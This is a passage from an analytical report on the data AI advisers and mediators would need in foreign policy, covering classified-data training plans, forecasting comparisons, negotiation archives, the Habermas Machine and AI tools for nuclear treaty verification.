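The cautious solution is to classify the whole model at the level of the most secret document in its training data, which greatly reduces the number of people who can use it. A government could instead train a separate model for each set of permissions, but ten compartments allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sets. The switchable modules that Roland and colleagues built for virology and other sensitive subjects might help, because ten compartments would then need only ten modules. Nobody appears to have tested such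 modules on real compartments, where a single leaked sentence can matter.

### The Pentagon's training plan

The US Defense Department already lets commercial models read classified material. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the United States reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in its capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and its attack on Iran.

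In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported that the department was also discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes this as the first known sign that makers of large language models might do so. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

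Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold both the classified data and a copy of a company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The department first wanted to test how well the models performed after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Reports named OpenAI and xAI as examples of possible participants, not as companies that had signed up.

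No public report up to early October 2026 seems to confirm that the planned training on classified data has begun. The recent news is about which models the military uses on its classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90 percent of the military's AI work on those networks had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. Michael also said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system built by Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both. The article calls some of the military's models "military-tuned" but does not indicate that they were tuned on classified data.

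### Outsiders against analysts with secret information

The best-known evidence on how much classified information helps forecasters comes from a four-year forecasting contest run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events without access to classified files. Meanwhile, intelligence analysts used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. They spent points on shares that paid out if an event happened, and the share price served as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

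Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the analysts' market. They work for Good Judgment, which sells forecasts and so has an interest in the result.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain that the winning method pooled "superforecasters", the most accurate 2 percent of the volunteers, with ordinary volunteers, and that no data exist on how individual superforecasters compared with individual analysts. Goldstein's data therefore don't show, as is often claimed, that superforecasters beat analysts with secret information by 30 percent. The 30 percent figure was in a Washington Post column from November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed.

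The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts had a market price. The project's method took each volunteer's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise or a promising psychological profile, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. This last step is called extremizing. A simple way to do it is to raise the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

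$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}.$$

With $a=2$, a combined forecast of 70 percent becomes about 84 percent. This can make sense when forecasters have different evidence. If ten people each say 70 percent for a different reason, the reasons together justify more confidence than any one of them does. The formula can therefore make a group's forecast more accurate without any new evidence.

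The volunteers' advantage largely disappears in a fairer comparison. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review written partly under forum names, reports that the volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The project's researchers also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although they say several of their other methods were within 2 percent of it.

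Goldstein's comparison shows that a good way of combining outsiders' forecasts can outweigh whatever advantage the analysts' market got from secret information. The information may still have helped the analysts, because nobody combined their forecasts with the same formula, which might have improved them just as much. The tie between the two markets is better evidence that secrets added little, but the people in the two markets differed in more than their access to secrets.

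A comment under the review, from a co-author of a white paper on government forecasting, gives some reasons why the analysts may have underperformed. Few people can trade in a classified market, which makes its prices less reliable. Analysts could also bet outside their specialities, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Experiments have also found that people give information more weight when it is secret, even when it is no better than public information, so access to classified material may have made some analysts' forecasts worse.

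### What analysts gain from one more report

Stastny and Lehner published a different comparison in 2018. They took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and turned each into a question for the analysts' market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability implied for each forecast. The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.416 for the readers' estimates.

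Both the market traders and the analysts who wrote the reports had access to secrets, so this result concerns the best way to use classified information, not its value. Mandel (2019) disputes the result in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. He found that the readers' estimates of what a report implied depended heavily on their own opinions, which they had given just beforehand. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts and the accuracy of these estimates correlated at 0.98. The study may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy more than the reports'.

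Mandel's reanalysis contains a more useful comparison for judging AI advice:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Analysts' prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers' error fell by 23 percent after they read a report. This is closer to a test of extra secret information than Goldstein's comparison is, because the same people answered the same questions twice. But their forecasts improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91, which could easily be chance. The readers were analysts with security clearances who already knew some secrets, so the 23 percent at best measures the value of one more report. Before the final forecast, the researchers also asked them to consider what had happened since the report came out, so recent news may explain part of the gain.

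The reports' conclusions seem to have been less useful than their other contents. When readers moved towards the forecast they thought a report implied, they became less accurate 81 times and more accurate 72 times. In 37 cases they moved away from that forecast, and 32 of them became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner think these readers had used the report's analysis to reach a better conclusion than the one in the report. Recent news could again explain the improvement, and 37 cases is a small sample. If Stastny and Lehner are right, though, an AI adviser might benefit more from the evidence in secret reports than from the forecasts in them.

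Both comparisons probably understate how useful secrets are to a negotiator or a minister. Questions in a public forecasting contest must have outcomes that outsiders can check, so nobody asks how many warheads are in a hidden bunker or what price the other side would privately accept. An average also hides rare but decisive cases, such as one question in 139 where a secret report might prevent a war.

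### Testing models on foreign policy

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which would give one model the same foreign-policy questions with and without classified files. Tests with public information can still show whether weak reasoning or missing information is more likely to be what limits the model's advice.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores seemed to beat those of the crowd of ordinary users, but the models still did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Models have improved since then, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench leaderboard, reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters.

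*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes what scores on market questions mean. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for these questions, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. By 11 August the leaderboard had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten the price after a correction for the large number of tests, although one AI system and the median superforecaster came close.

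This weakens the claim of parity, but it also suggests the market price already reflects most of what forecasters can learn from public information. If so, better reasoning would add little on these questions, and any remaining gain would have to come from information traders don't have. The size of that gain depends on how many outcomes are secret and how many are still undecided.

A strategic adviser must recommend actions as well as forecast events. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a study by CSIS and the data company Scale AI, put models in invented international crises and recorded their choices on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The aim was to identify each model's tendencies, and the scenarios had no right answers.

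CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to recommend escalating a conflict, while Claude, GPT and some others tended to recommend reducing it. All eight models recommended escalation more often when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising China or Russia. The think tank suspects that the models disagree because of differences in training data and fine-tuning.

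CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that the results cover 66,473 data points. But even the conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), covers old models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence of how today's models lean. The general problem may remain, however. A model that leans towards escalation could interpret an ambiguous secret cable as a threat, and more cables wouldn't necessarily correct this. A government would have to test for such leanings separately, preferably on past crises for which it now knows what the other side was planning.

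### A permission that each government controls

Unlike most other inputs that AI lacks, classified information already exists in a usable form. Laboratory skills take months of practice, and a negotiator may never have written down why a concession worked. A government that wants its AI adviser to read intelligence reports mainly needs to allow it, provide a secure network, and find a willing supplier.

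The Pentagon can change AI suppliers for classified work fairly quickly. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and had replaced the company's models in about 90 percent of its classified work by September. The dispute that led to the declaration also shows that the Pentagon needs a supplier to agree to its terms. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the department insisted on being free to use the models for "all lawful purposes", as Vincent reported.

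Officials who are allowed to use a model at work may still not get a good tool. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official connect a model to an inbox or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. This is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, but a classified network is likely to have at least as many restrictions. For a while, a government may have to choose between a better tool that can't use classified information and a worse one that can.

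Governments can also change what counts as secret. On 7 October, the Pentagon announced a test in which AI will help manage how it classifies information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In a memo, the Pentagon blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". If the pilot speeds up declassification, some of the Pentagon's information might reach outsiders and their models sooner.

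A government can remove this bottleneck only for itself. The United States can give an American model access to its own classified files but not to China's, and it is unlikely to let a foreign mediator's model read American files. The United States and China could therefore each have a well-informed private AI adviser long before there is a shared one with enough information to predict what both sides would accept. A small state with few spies or satellites has less classified information to give a model, and buying a better model won't give it access to other states' secrets.

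## Negotiation records and AI mediators

A mediator must find terms that both sides would accept, usually without seeing either side's secret files. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party helps two or more parties, with their consent, to prevent, manage or resolve a conflict. To train an AI mediator on examples, a developer would want the full history of many negotiations: every offer in order, the worst terms each side would have accepted, what each side told the mediator in separate meetings, and why proposals failed.

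Hardly any of this appears in a final agreement. Suppose two armies are negotiating the width of a buffer zone. One army wants at least $a$ kilometres, the other will accept at most $b$, and they sign a treaty that sets the width at $x$. Someone who reads the treaty learns only that

$$a\le x\le b.$$

A width of 20 kilometres would fit limits of 10 and 30, which leave plenty of room for a deal, or limits of 19 and 21, where one clumsy proposal might have ended the talks. If $a$ is greater than $b$, the talks fail and may leave no public document.

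### What the public can read

PA-X is the most comprehensive collection of final peace agreement texts, according to PeaceRep, the research consortium that maintains it. PeaceRep's *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset now updated to Version 10* (2026) counts 2,257 agreements from over 170 peace processes between 1990 and 2025. Researchers have translated the texts into English and coded them for 230 subjects. PeaceRep adds new texts quickly, and the latest update includes 63 agreements from 2025. But the PA-X website notes that its local agreements collection contains only written, formally agreed and public documents, although people often settle local conflicts informally.

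Uppsala University's conflict data programme has a smaller collection of 355 agreements from 1975 to 2018. As Högbladh explains in *Peace Agreements in Armed Conflicts*, it includes both successful and failed agreements. This helps show which settlements last, but the collection leaves out talks that never produced an agreement.

Drafts and meeting notes mostly sit in government archives, which release them decades later. The US State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States* has more than 450 volumes of memos, cables and minutes. US law calls for publication within 30 years of the events, but declassification often takes longer. At Camp David in 1978, President Jimmy Carter's team wrote about 23 drafts in 13 days while mediating between Egypt and Israel. The volume on those talks came out in 2014. Its documents are mainly American, so they record what Egyptian and Israeli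 leaders told the Americans, which may differ from what those leaders told their own cabinets.

Leaked records come out sooner but are less complete. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 US diplomatic cables, some of them less than a year old. None was top secret, and each gives only an American diplomat's account of events. The Palestine Papers, nearly 1,700 files that Al Jazeera published in 2011, are closer to a negotiating record because they include minutes of talks with Israel and offers on territory. But they come from the Palestinian side and contain little about how Israeli leaders decided what to offer.

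Memoirs sometimes explain why a leader made a concession. But their authors write years later and often want to defend what they did, so a model would learn their self-justifications along with the facts.

Some developers are working with these materials anyway. UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, a Ukrainian summary of an Economist article, describes a simulator that CSIS built from expert data, media analysis and 374 peace agreements. Users enter their priorities, and the model drafts a peace deal for Ukraine and estimates how acceptable the main parties would find its provisions. The University of California, Berkeley, is training an adviser solely on US National Security Council documents going back to 1951. The CSIS data include many outcomes but little of the bargaining behind them, and the Berkeley documents cover only one government's deliberations.

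### Why the records stay closed

The UN guidance lists confidentiality among the factors that help persuade parties to accept mediation. Suppose a rebel commander tells a mediator that his movement could give up a northern province. If this leaks, the government will demand the province and offer nothing in return, and his own fighters may replace him.

Publishing such notes to train AI would therefore make later notes less useful. A commander who expects publication will repeat his public position in private, so the mediator's notes will contain little that isn't already public. Parties also choose their mediators, and they would probably avoid one who passed notes to AI developers. Exposure can also harm the negotiators themselves. Saeb Erekat, the chief Palestinian negotiator, announced his resignation within weeks of the Palestine Papers' publication, after an inquiry traced the leak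 to his office.

A long delay reduces the harm but doesn't always remove it. The UN has been trying to settle the Cyprus dispute since the 1960s, so a private concession from 30 years ago could still embarrass a negotiator.

An organisation could instead train a model on its closed files without publishing them. The UN's Mediation Support Unit would be a natural place to try this, because the guidance describes it as the UN's repository of mediation knowledge and lessons learned. The parties would still have to believe that no user could extract their words from the model, and this is hard to guarantee, as it is with classified files.

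### Few cases, with one outcome each

Even if every archive were opened, the dataset would be small. PA-X's 2,257 agreements come from just over 170 peace processes, about 13 per process, and agreements from the same process share parties and history. Of the 63 agreements from 2025, 30 came from Colombia and 11 from the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo.

By a rough calculation, 170 processes are too few to reliably detect even a large effect from a mediation technique. Suppose a technique raises the chance of a settlement from 50 to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect with the usual statistical test, researchers would need nearly 400 negotiations with the technique and nearly 400 without it, even if they could assign it at random.

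Researchers can't assign proposals to negotiations at random or rerun failed talks with a different proposal. Mediators also have reasons for their choices. If they save a proposal such as joint control of a port for the hardest disputes, it will fail often, and a model trained on the record may wrongly rate joint control as a bad idea.

### Simulations, role play and smaller disputes

Simulation lets researchers rerun the same dispute with different mediator messages and compare how the conversation goes, which nobody can do with a real ceasefire. *CC-Mediation* (2026) is a dataset of 1,661 simulated conversations in which people from different cultures come into conflict. A language model first writes a whole conversation. The researchers then discard everything after the conflict breaks out, insert one message from an AI mediator, and have the same model continue. But each conversation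 has only about 11 messages from the speakers and one from the mediator, whereas peace talks can last for years.

The bigger weakness is that language models decide how the parties react. According to UNIAN's summary, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University said that Meta's language model, Llama, chose force in 45 percent of cases in simulations, while some other models were too accommodating. A proposal might succeed or fail depending on which model simulates a party. A mediator trained on such talks may get better at calming language models but not people.

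Basing simulations on real disputes helps only partly. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used 330 real civil disputes, but language models still played the people in them.

Former diplomats could play the parties more realistically because they know how delegations stall and bluff, though their time is expensive. They could play the same crisis several times with different proposals. But they wouldn't lose territory or office by conceding in a role play, so they may give way more easily than real leaders would. They would also have to guess at limits that real leaders never revealed.

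Commercial and community disputes have real stakes and are much more common than wars, but their records are usually confidential too. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Practice Guideline 1* (2007) quotes a rule that parties, advisers and mediators must keep information from a mediation confidential unless the law requires or permits otherwise. Developers would need consent from everyone involved, and people whose talks went badly might be less willing to give it. Business disputes also differ from wars because, if mediation fails, a court can usually decide the case and enforce its decision. Two armies have no such court, so a model trained on business disputes might overestimate how much trust there is between sides in a war.

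AI could also help collect records before a negotiation begins. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each person, learns their preferences and writes a report for the mediator. The researchers compared it with a human mediator in two studies of a conflict between roommates. With the participants' permission, such interviews could record what each side initially wanted, information that final agreements leave out.

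### The Habermas Machine

Another way to get the missing data is to bring together people who disagree and record what they accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, did this on a large scale in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system that writes statements a divided group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could debate under ideal conditions.

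The study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 possible group statements, and a much smaller model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then chose a statement by combining the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election.

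The group ranked several statements chosen this way. Members then criticised the top one, again in private, and the system wrote revised versions. Carter's team did something similar at Camp David when it kept redrafting one text in response to each side's objections.

The training signal came from people's rankings and ratings. Tessler and colleagues trained the system on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who had discussed 1,630 questions. They split each ranking into pairs and trained the small model to give every statement a score $r$ for each person, so that the chance of that person preferring statement $A$ to statement $B$ was

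$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If two statements have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being ranked above the other, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73 percent. Because the same person ranked several statements on the same question, the model could learn how people respond to alternative proposals. Peace archives have almost no data of this kind.

The researchers compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly making one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The group preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and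 more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the AI would do against a professional. They also wrote only one statement per question and could not revise it after criticism. That step mattered for the AI, since participants in three other sets of groups preferred its revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time.

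The process also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Views did not converge in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. But in an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may come from private consultation followed by a good draft, whether a person or an AI writes it.

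Because the stakes were low, the hardest parts of peacemaking remain untested. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement and had little reason to hide what they would accept. They didn't have to persuade an army or a parliament to accept the result, and they made no agreement that anyone could break. Even so, views on Brexit did not change in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, though support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 percent.

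A statement that everyone endorses may also make a poor treaty. The UN guidance advises making agreements as precise as possible, because the parties can later argue over every vague clause. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that aiming for endorsement in large groups could produce bland statements with little content. It adds that participants who never meet can't build trust, which may make an agreement harder to carry out.

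### Trials in peace processes

Most reported uses of AI in peace processes in 2025 and 2026 involve consulting the public or helping staff prepare. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) has an AI platform through which senior officials can consult up to 1,000 people in real time. DPPA's *MYA Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that donor money helped the department expand these digital dialogues during 2025. DPPA also trains its political officers to use generative AI for conflict analysis and briefings.

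In Sudan, the peacebuilding organisation Build Up has used a tool called Mersal to consult thousands of people, mainly through automated WhatsApp conversations. *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?* (Slachmuijlder, 2025) describes the tool as a way to widen participation during the war, not as a substitute for a peace process. These consultations could produce useful data on what the public would accept, but not on what the commanders would accept.

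Peace organisations have also been cautious about giving AI a larger role. CMI, a foundation set up by the Finnish mediator Martti Ahtisaari, has published *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*, which require human judgement in all decisions and informed consent to how AI tools use people's data. CMI also wants the parties to decide whether and how to use AI in their talks. In April 2026 it held a webinar with the UN and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). PRIO's *Can AI make peace mediation more inclusive?* (2026) reports that speakers drew on experience from Afghanistan, Armenia and Sudan.

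Negotiators can use AI for their own side without anyone else's agreement. Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of Vladimir Putin, said that AI helps prepare negotiations and can suggest how an agreement might better reflect Russia's position. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* reports that he did not say whether he had used AI in the talks on a deal with Ukraine, although the headline of UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) links his remarks to such a deal.

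None of these reports describes an AI system mediating between warring parties, and lack of data may not be the main reason. Slachmuijlder also discusses the International Panel on the Information Environment's review of more than 600 documents. The panel attributes slow adoption to problems such as unreliable electricity and internet in conflict zones, tools designed mainly in English, and pilot projects that rarely last.

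### Can a mediator do without the records?

There is a good case that an AI mediator doesn't need private records. Human mediators rely on general social skill, some experience and the facts the parties tell them, not on thousands of secret transcripts. Language models may pick up much of that skill from ordinary conversation, and they can take in a long briefing at once. The UN guidance also calls the parties' political will the determining factor for success. Where neither side wants peace, a better-trained mediator would achieve little.

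Tests of AI advice give this view some support. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution, asked six models for advice on real situations in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025) reports that they scored an average of 27 out of 100 for following basic professional practice. IFIT's follow-up, *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025), found that a short set of instructions in the prompt could reduce the main weaknesses. The models seem to have already learned much of what good practice requires but not to have applied it by default, which is easy to fix.

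But general progress has not fixed this problem yet. IFIT (2026) repeated the test on newer versions of the models and found an average score of 37.1, with no model reaching 50. The scores measure how far experts approve of the advice, so they don't show whether it leads to peace.

The Habermas Machine provides mixed evidence on whether AI mediators need specialized training data. It worked on topics that the researchers had kept out of its training data, so at least some of what it learned carries over to new disputes. But Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model given only instructions. The essay on the system attributes this mainly to training on people's actual preferences. Current models are much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro and might not need that training. Even if they do, the researchers got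 their data from paid volunteers, without needing any government to open its archives.

An AI mediator that relies on the parties for facts can be misled, because parties bluff. A human mediator can check their claims with old contacts or notice who stays silent at dinner. Systems that process both sides' secrets without revealing them might make honesty safer, but a party could still lie to the system. The model's own facts may also vary with the language of the question. Slachmuijlder cites a study in which ChatGPT-3.5's figures for deaths in Israeli airstrikes on Gaza were on average 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. Newer models may do better, but even a small difference could make a mediator look biased.

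Private records would probably help most with judging whether a leader is bluffing or whether an offer would come too soon. Both judgments depend on how people behave when a concession could lose them a war or their position, a risk that volunteers and simulated generals don't face. A general model with honest briefings from both sides may already have most of what it needs to draft texts and search for trades between issues, though persuading both sides to brief the same model may be the harder part.

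## Inspection and sensor data for checking treaties

Each side of a treaty needs to check whether the other is keeping it. Inspectors use data such as camera footage, ground vibrations and radiation readings, and AI could help interpret all of these. But a developer's access to the data depends on who owns the sensors and who may see their output, and a model's usefulness depends on who acts on its results. These arrangements differ greatly between civilian nuclear plants, nuclear tests and warheads.

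### Cameras inside nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It says it carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It monitors the material between visits with cameras that run around the clock, and maintained over 1,300 of them in 2021.

States give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) footage, samples and declarations in confidence, so an outside developer can't download them. Inspectors compare the footage with what the plant's operator declared. A group of IAEA staff then evaluates everything the agency knows about that state. The agency's board, made up of governments, can refer a state to the UN Security Council.

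Most of the footage shows nothing of interest. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, are now introducing it across the EU. It reduced the events they had to review by hand from 700 in six months to 11, a cut of 98 percent. The centre, the European Commission's research service, built the tool and claims it still spots everything that matters, but gives no miss rate. Without one, the 98 percent cut is hard to interpret, because discarding all the footage would reduce the events to review by 100 percent.

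In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because no ready-made model recognised the relevant objects and those objects vary a lot from plant to plant. Each model combines a general vision model with a small yes-or-no classifier. To save labour, the tool chooses which images an inspector should label and copies the labels to similar images.

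This fits the filtering experiments, in which general ability made specialised data easy to use but didn't replace it. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* describes an earlier test that also needed little data. A model trained on about 1,900 images scored 92.9 percent on a measure that rewards finding the relevant objects and penalises false detections, and smaller training sets did nearly as well. But the researchers chose the 475 test images at random, probably from the same collection, so the model might do much worse at an unfamiliar plant.

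Newer general models might need even fewer labels. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) built tools that let a reviewer search images by typing a description. They tried the tools on realistic images captured during a training exercise, processing the images overnight and showing participants the results on the last day. The participants liked the text searches, but their approval is weak evidence about how many events the tools would miss in a real plant.

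The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 outside experts, concludes that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. This is partly because the models of January 2025 were much weaker than today's, but it also reflects a view about who should be responsible for an accusation, which better models wouldn't necessarily change.

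### Listening for nuclear tests

Data on nuclear tests is much easier to get. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that records vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) and radioactive particles and gases in the air. The state that hosts a station owns the data, but the station sends it to the CTBTO in Vienna almost immediately, and every member state can see it.

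According to its *For Researchers and Experts*, the CTBTO also gives researchers access to the data under free contracts, for purposes that range from tracking whales to improving machine-learning methods for detecting events. The contracts have legal conditions, and the archive covers about two decades, according to Kusmierczyk-Michulec and Phiri.

Analysts have also labelled much of this data in the course of their work. *The International Data Centre infrasound processing system, a 25 years travel* reports that expert analysts reviewed over 40,000 infrasound events in the ten years after the system began operating in 2010. The organisation is still looking for better methods. In *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, Chi (2025) invited researchers to bring machine-learning solutions to Vienna in May 2026.

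The organisation supplies data and analysis, but its members decide whether an event was a nuclear test. They may disagree, partly because they also have their own secret sources. In February 2026 a senior American diplomat, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out secret nuclear tests and disguising the explosions. AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026) reported that he said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. These would have been very small compared with the Hiroshima bomb, which had a yield of about 15,000 tons. China denied the accusation.

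An inspection of the suspected site could help settle such a dispute, but the test-ban treaty allows one only after it enters into force, and several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Researchers can study two decades of the network's recordings, but the organisation can't yet send inspectors to the site.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Even inspectors may not be allowed to see detailed data on warheads. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle a hundred warheads. The inspectors need to check that each object is a real warhead and not a steel box with some uranium inside. They could do this with a detailed radiation measurement, but it could also reveal how the warhead works. Princeton Alumni Weekly gives this as one reason why past negotiations focused on missiles, bombers and submarines instead of the warheads themselves.

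The usual solution is an information barrier, which is hardware or software that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only a result, such as a green or red light. The host country wants to be sure that nothing else gets out, while the inspector wants proof that the light hasn't been rigged to always show green.

*Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* uses machine learning to reduce how much secret information is stored. Its classifier processes gamma rays one pulse at a time and never stores the full spectrum, which could reveal the warhead's design. It keeps only a reduced summary, which it uses to decide whether the object resembles a warhead. The researchers trained the system both to classify accurately and to make the spectrum hard to reconstruct from the summary.

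A zero-knowledge measurement never records the secret. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues demonstrated such a system in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025). It detects fast neutrons through a patterned mask, and it gave correct results for both objects that should pass and objects that should fail.

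A simplified version shows how two objects can be compared without an image of either. Let $a_i$ be the number of neutrons that patch $i$ of a trusted warhead sends towards the detector, and $b_i$ the number from the same patch of the inspected object. As the mask moves, $m_i(t)$ is 1 when it lets through neutrons from the trusted warhead's patch and 0 when it blocks them. The pattern does the opposite for the other object, so the detector counts

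$$\sum_i\left[a_i m_i(t)+b_i\bigl(1-m_i(t)\bigr)\right]=\sum_i b_i+\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\,m_i(t).$$

If the objects are identical, the last sum is zero and the count stays flat as the mask moves, whereas the count generally rises and falls if they differ. The inspector can watch the whole measurement because a flat line contains no picture of the warhead. The count would still show the objects' total neutron emission, which the host might also want to hide.

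Marleau told R&D World that CONFIDANTE, unlike other zero-knowledge methods, doesn't need an instrument pre-loaded with sensitive information. Inspectors therefore have one less secret to take on trust. But the method shows only that two objects match. Two identical fakes would pass, so inspectors also need a reference they trust, such as a warhead they picked at random from a deployed missile.

### Few violations to learn from

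Inspectors have plenty of data on normal activity but little on cheating. *Providing Data for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* describes an open collection of over 100,000 recordings of past nuclear explosions. Countries have carried out only about 2,000 nuclear tests, so many of these must be recordings of the same explosion from different stations. Most of the tests took place before the mid-1990s, and few were attempts to fool a modern monitoring network.

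Images of known nuclear sites may be misleading examples for a model meant to find secret ones. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) built one of the datasets in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation* from images of well-known nuclear complexes. A model might learn to recognise such complexes very well and still miss a small plant under a mountain, because a government hiding a plant will try to make it look different.

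Having so few examples makes it hard even to measure how well a detector works. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. If a new model caught six out of six such tests, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 61 percent, because a model with that rate would catch all six about 5 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 90 percent, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because thousands of ordinary events are available for testing.

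Rare violations also make a good detector produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model checks 1,000 sites, of which 2 are breaking the treaty. It catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sites. The expected number of true alerts is $2\times 0.9=1.8$, and the expected number of false ones is $998\times 0.01\approx 10$. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{1.8}{1.8+9.98}\approx 15\%.$$

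Some improvements help much more than others:

| Version of the system | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 1.8 | 10.0 | 15% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 2.0 | 10.0 | 17% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |
| First version, plus a second independent check of each alert | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |

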